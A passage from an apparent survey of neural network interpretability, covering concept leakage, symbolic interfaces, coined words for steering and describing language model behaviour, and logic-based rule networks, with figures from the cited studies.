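Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use causal interventions to define the problem. In their framework, real properties of a scene cause the input, and the network turns the input into a representation. A variable in the representation is free of leakage if fixing one property of the scene protects that variable from changes to all the others. In our example, with C for "close", S for "fast" and M for the score, one way to measure leakage is

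leakage = average over c of max over s of | E[M | do(C = c)] − E[M | do(C = c, S = s)] |

Here E is the average, and "do" means that we set a property ourselves rather than waiting for it to occur. Suppose a quarter of cars are fast. Among cars that we place close to an obstacle, the average score is 0.675. If we also make them fast, it rises to 0.9, a difference of 0.225. The largest difference for cars that aren't close is also 0.225, so the leakage is 0.225, whereas a clean score would have zero leakage.

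The interventions are necessary because properties often occur together. Drivers tend to slow down near obstacles, so even a score for "close" that depended only on distance would correlate with speed in recorded data. Setting the speed directly shows whether the score depends on it.

Passing on only "yes" or "no" would remove the leakage in this example, but the next layer would lose information it was using. A score without leakage can also be hard to interpret. For example, a score that depends only on distance but rises and falls several times as the car approaches would be a poor measure of "close". Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment with a particular person's concepts, which is stricter than requiring no leakage. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to a patient.

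### Yes-or-no words for graded quantities

At distance 0.5, the braking network outputs a force of 0.48 for a speed of 0.74 and a force of 0.52 for a speed of 0.76. Only the second speed counts as "fast", so the label separates two nearly identical cases and groups the second with a car at full speed, for which the force is 1. Any cut-off for "fast" would cause the same problem because the network's output changes smoothly with speed.

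Thresholds also hide how small effects add up. Leandro compares decision trees, which split each quantity at a cut-off, with graded logic. Suppose a patient scores 0.55 on each of two risk factors for heart disease, both scaled from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, the patient has neither risk factor, so "neither is present" is true. In graded logic, the same statement has the value max(0, 1 − 0.55 − 0.55) = 0, which means it is completely false. The graded formula adds the two scores, so two moderate risks can count as much as one severe risk.

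Graded logic has its own drawback, which is that "and" can combine two half-true statements into a completely false one. Few people would expect this, but it happens in the braking network when distance and speed are both 0.5.

### Symbols as a common language

One response is to accept the mismatch and use human words anyway. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that people need symbols to communicate with AI systems, whether or not the systems need symbols for their own reasoning. Without them, people would have to learn the system's internal representations or exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements, which takes far too much mental effort for complex tasks. They propose giving every system a symbolic interface, alongside other channels, that uses words its users already understand.

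They acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and that the link between words and data is "noisy at best". The vocabulary will usually be incomplete, so the system must detect when it needs another word. If an AI system surpasses human experts, it may also have to teach them new concepts.

An explanation in familiar words can be easy to understand but false. If the car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that it detected a red light. The action is correct, but there may be no red light in the picture. Someone who reads the explanation without seeing the picture has no reason to doubt it. Familiar words make this worse, because people assume that a variable named "pedestrian" detects pedestrians.

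Kambhampati and colleagues partly address this problem by having users supply labelled examples of each concept, which rules out a swap like this one. But correct labels for "red light" show only that the interface uses the word properly, not that the system stopped because of a red light. User satisfaction doesn't show this either, since a false explanation can be as clear and pleasant to read as a true one.

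Their main claim still holds despite this objection, because a correction would need words too. But the objection undermines the idea that an explanation is good enough if it makes sense to its audience. A good explanation should also make predictions that someone can check. "The car stops only for red lights" predicts that the car won't stop for a pedestrian under a green light, and a single test refutes that. Nonverbal evidence can also help. For example, a saliency map would probably highlight the pedestrian, which would contradict the verbal explanation.

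### New words for machine concepts

Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that a system's own abstractions will match ours. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the same premise but conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts. For example, researchers found a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new label such as "sentiment_M", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours. They accept that a long description in ordinary words might convey any concept, but compare this to explaining what a house is every time you mention one.

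There is some evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. In one study, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Their own method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the list for the new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. They tried this on Google's Gemma in three ways:

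- **Length:** the original model never met the requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, in their test. With a new word in place of "ensure" in the request, many more responses did.
- **Variety:** the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the right number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time within ten guesses. A new word for variety raised the success rate considerably.
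- **Quality:** they trained a word on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. Requests for "extremely good" responses, using the new word, got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, and requests for "extremely not good" ones got 3.2.

Only the word for quality conveys a machine's concept to people, and its effect is modest. People also have to read the responses to learn what the word means, which is how someone noticed that the "not good" request for a tiramisu recipe produced a refusal.

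Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, therefore prompted the model to describe its new words. They trained words for seven behaviours in a small Gemma model and collected its answers to questions about each word, which a second model summarised as an instruction. They then replaced the new word with either the instruction or a single synonym from the model, and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. In this table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

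| Behaviour | New word | Written instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The instructions often worked about as well as the words they described, even though the training contained no descriptions. But a high score doesn't prove that an instruction is accurate. The instruction for wrong answers is to produce random words, cut-off sentences and refusals, and it doesn't mention sensible answers that are false. Gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, so the instruction could score well without describing what the new word does.

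Some of the synonyms a model gives for a word would mean nothing to a person. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma, for example, gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. A model's description of itself can therefore mislead readers, because an ordinary English word can affect models in ways its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest.

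Most of these behaviours are human ideas that the model learned from examples. Another test came closer to a machine's concept by using a new word for responses to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability. The word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the word 74%.

New words also burden whoever has to learn them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites research in which replacing one word in a text with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation on average.

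Coining a word is easier when the concept has an exact definition. An engineer could invent a word for "speed and distance add up to at least 1.5", the nameless condition behind h₂ ≥ 0.5 in the braking network, and Fanoos could use it like any other predicate. A word that exists only as a list of numbers in a language model has no such definition, so people have to work out its meaning from its effects. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

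### Networks that can be read as logic

A more radical response is to build networks whose steps are logical from the start. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network from small blocks with at most nine yes-or-no inputs each. A block therefore has at most 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, so a program can try them all and write the result as a logical formula, however complicated the block's weights are. The network learns cut-offs that turn numbers into yes-or-no inputs, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of the rules' outputs.

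In their example, a block with four inputs outputs "yes" only if the first three are false and the fourth is true. The network applies it at two places in the list "male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK". This gives two rules:

- born in the US, not male, not married and didn't go to university
- born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and didn't go to university

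Since nobody is born in both countries, the program can drop "not born in the US" from the second rule without changing any real prediction.

These networks lose little accuracy. When predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, they reached an AUC of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for an ordinary deep network. They also handle genetic data with over 20,000 inputs, on which two other rule learners failed to converge. But their rule sets are long. The accurate version of the income model has 288 rules with a total size of 22,896. A smaller version has 130 rules and a total size of 673, but its accuracy is 84.2% instead of 85.1%. A competing method, which builds a linear model from rules, reached 85.2% with 16 rules and a total size of 23. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that this method offers a better compromise between accuracy and size, though it can't handle the genetic data or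 more than two classes.

The rules match the network exactly at first, but the program then shortens the list by merging rules that nearly always agree, which can change some predictions. Merging and the other simplifications together lowered the accuracy of the small income model from 84.6% to 84.2%.

Leandro's Łukasiewicz networks keep graded quantities instead of using cut-offs, but they are much harder to train. One new result is that shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, always produce a readable unit. The unit computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. This guarantee is weak because the two statements the unit joins may themselves be unreadable.

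In experiments on six datasets, only one network gave a formula that was exact throughout. The formula was for MONK-3, an artificial problem about the features of robots, and was right 97.2% of the time. That was a single run, and the average over ten runs was 71.4%. Leandro also presents a readable rule for heart disease that uses five of 22 inputs and was right for 85% of test patients. But the results table lists the same training method at 60% accuracy on this dataset in all ten runs. The 85% run can't be one of those ten, so it is weak evidence of what a typical run would produce.

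| | Truth Table rules | Łukasiewicz networks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of numbers | learned cut-offs | degrees from 0 to 1 |
| Exact formula | for every network, before merging rules | for one network in the experiments |
| Accuracy | close to ordinary networks | best averages of 60% to 71% |
| Size of the description | hundreds or thousands of rules | a few variables in the best cases |
| Most inputs tested | 23,689 | 111 |
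| Tasks | two or more classes, and numbers | two classes only |

Truth Table rules are the stronger option for most practical purposes, although they still impose sharp cut-offs on graded quantities. Neither method explains a network that is already in use, because an engineer would have to train a new one to replace it. Both also depend on named inputs, such as "married" or "blood pressure". With camera images, the logic would be only as reliable as the detectors that supply its concepts.
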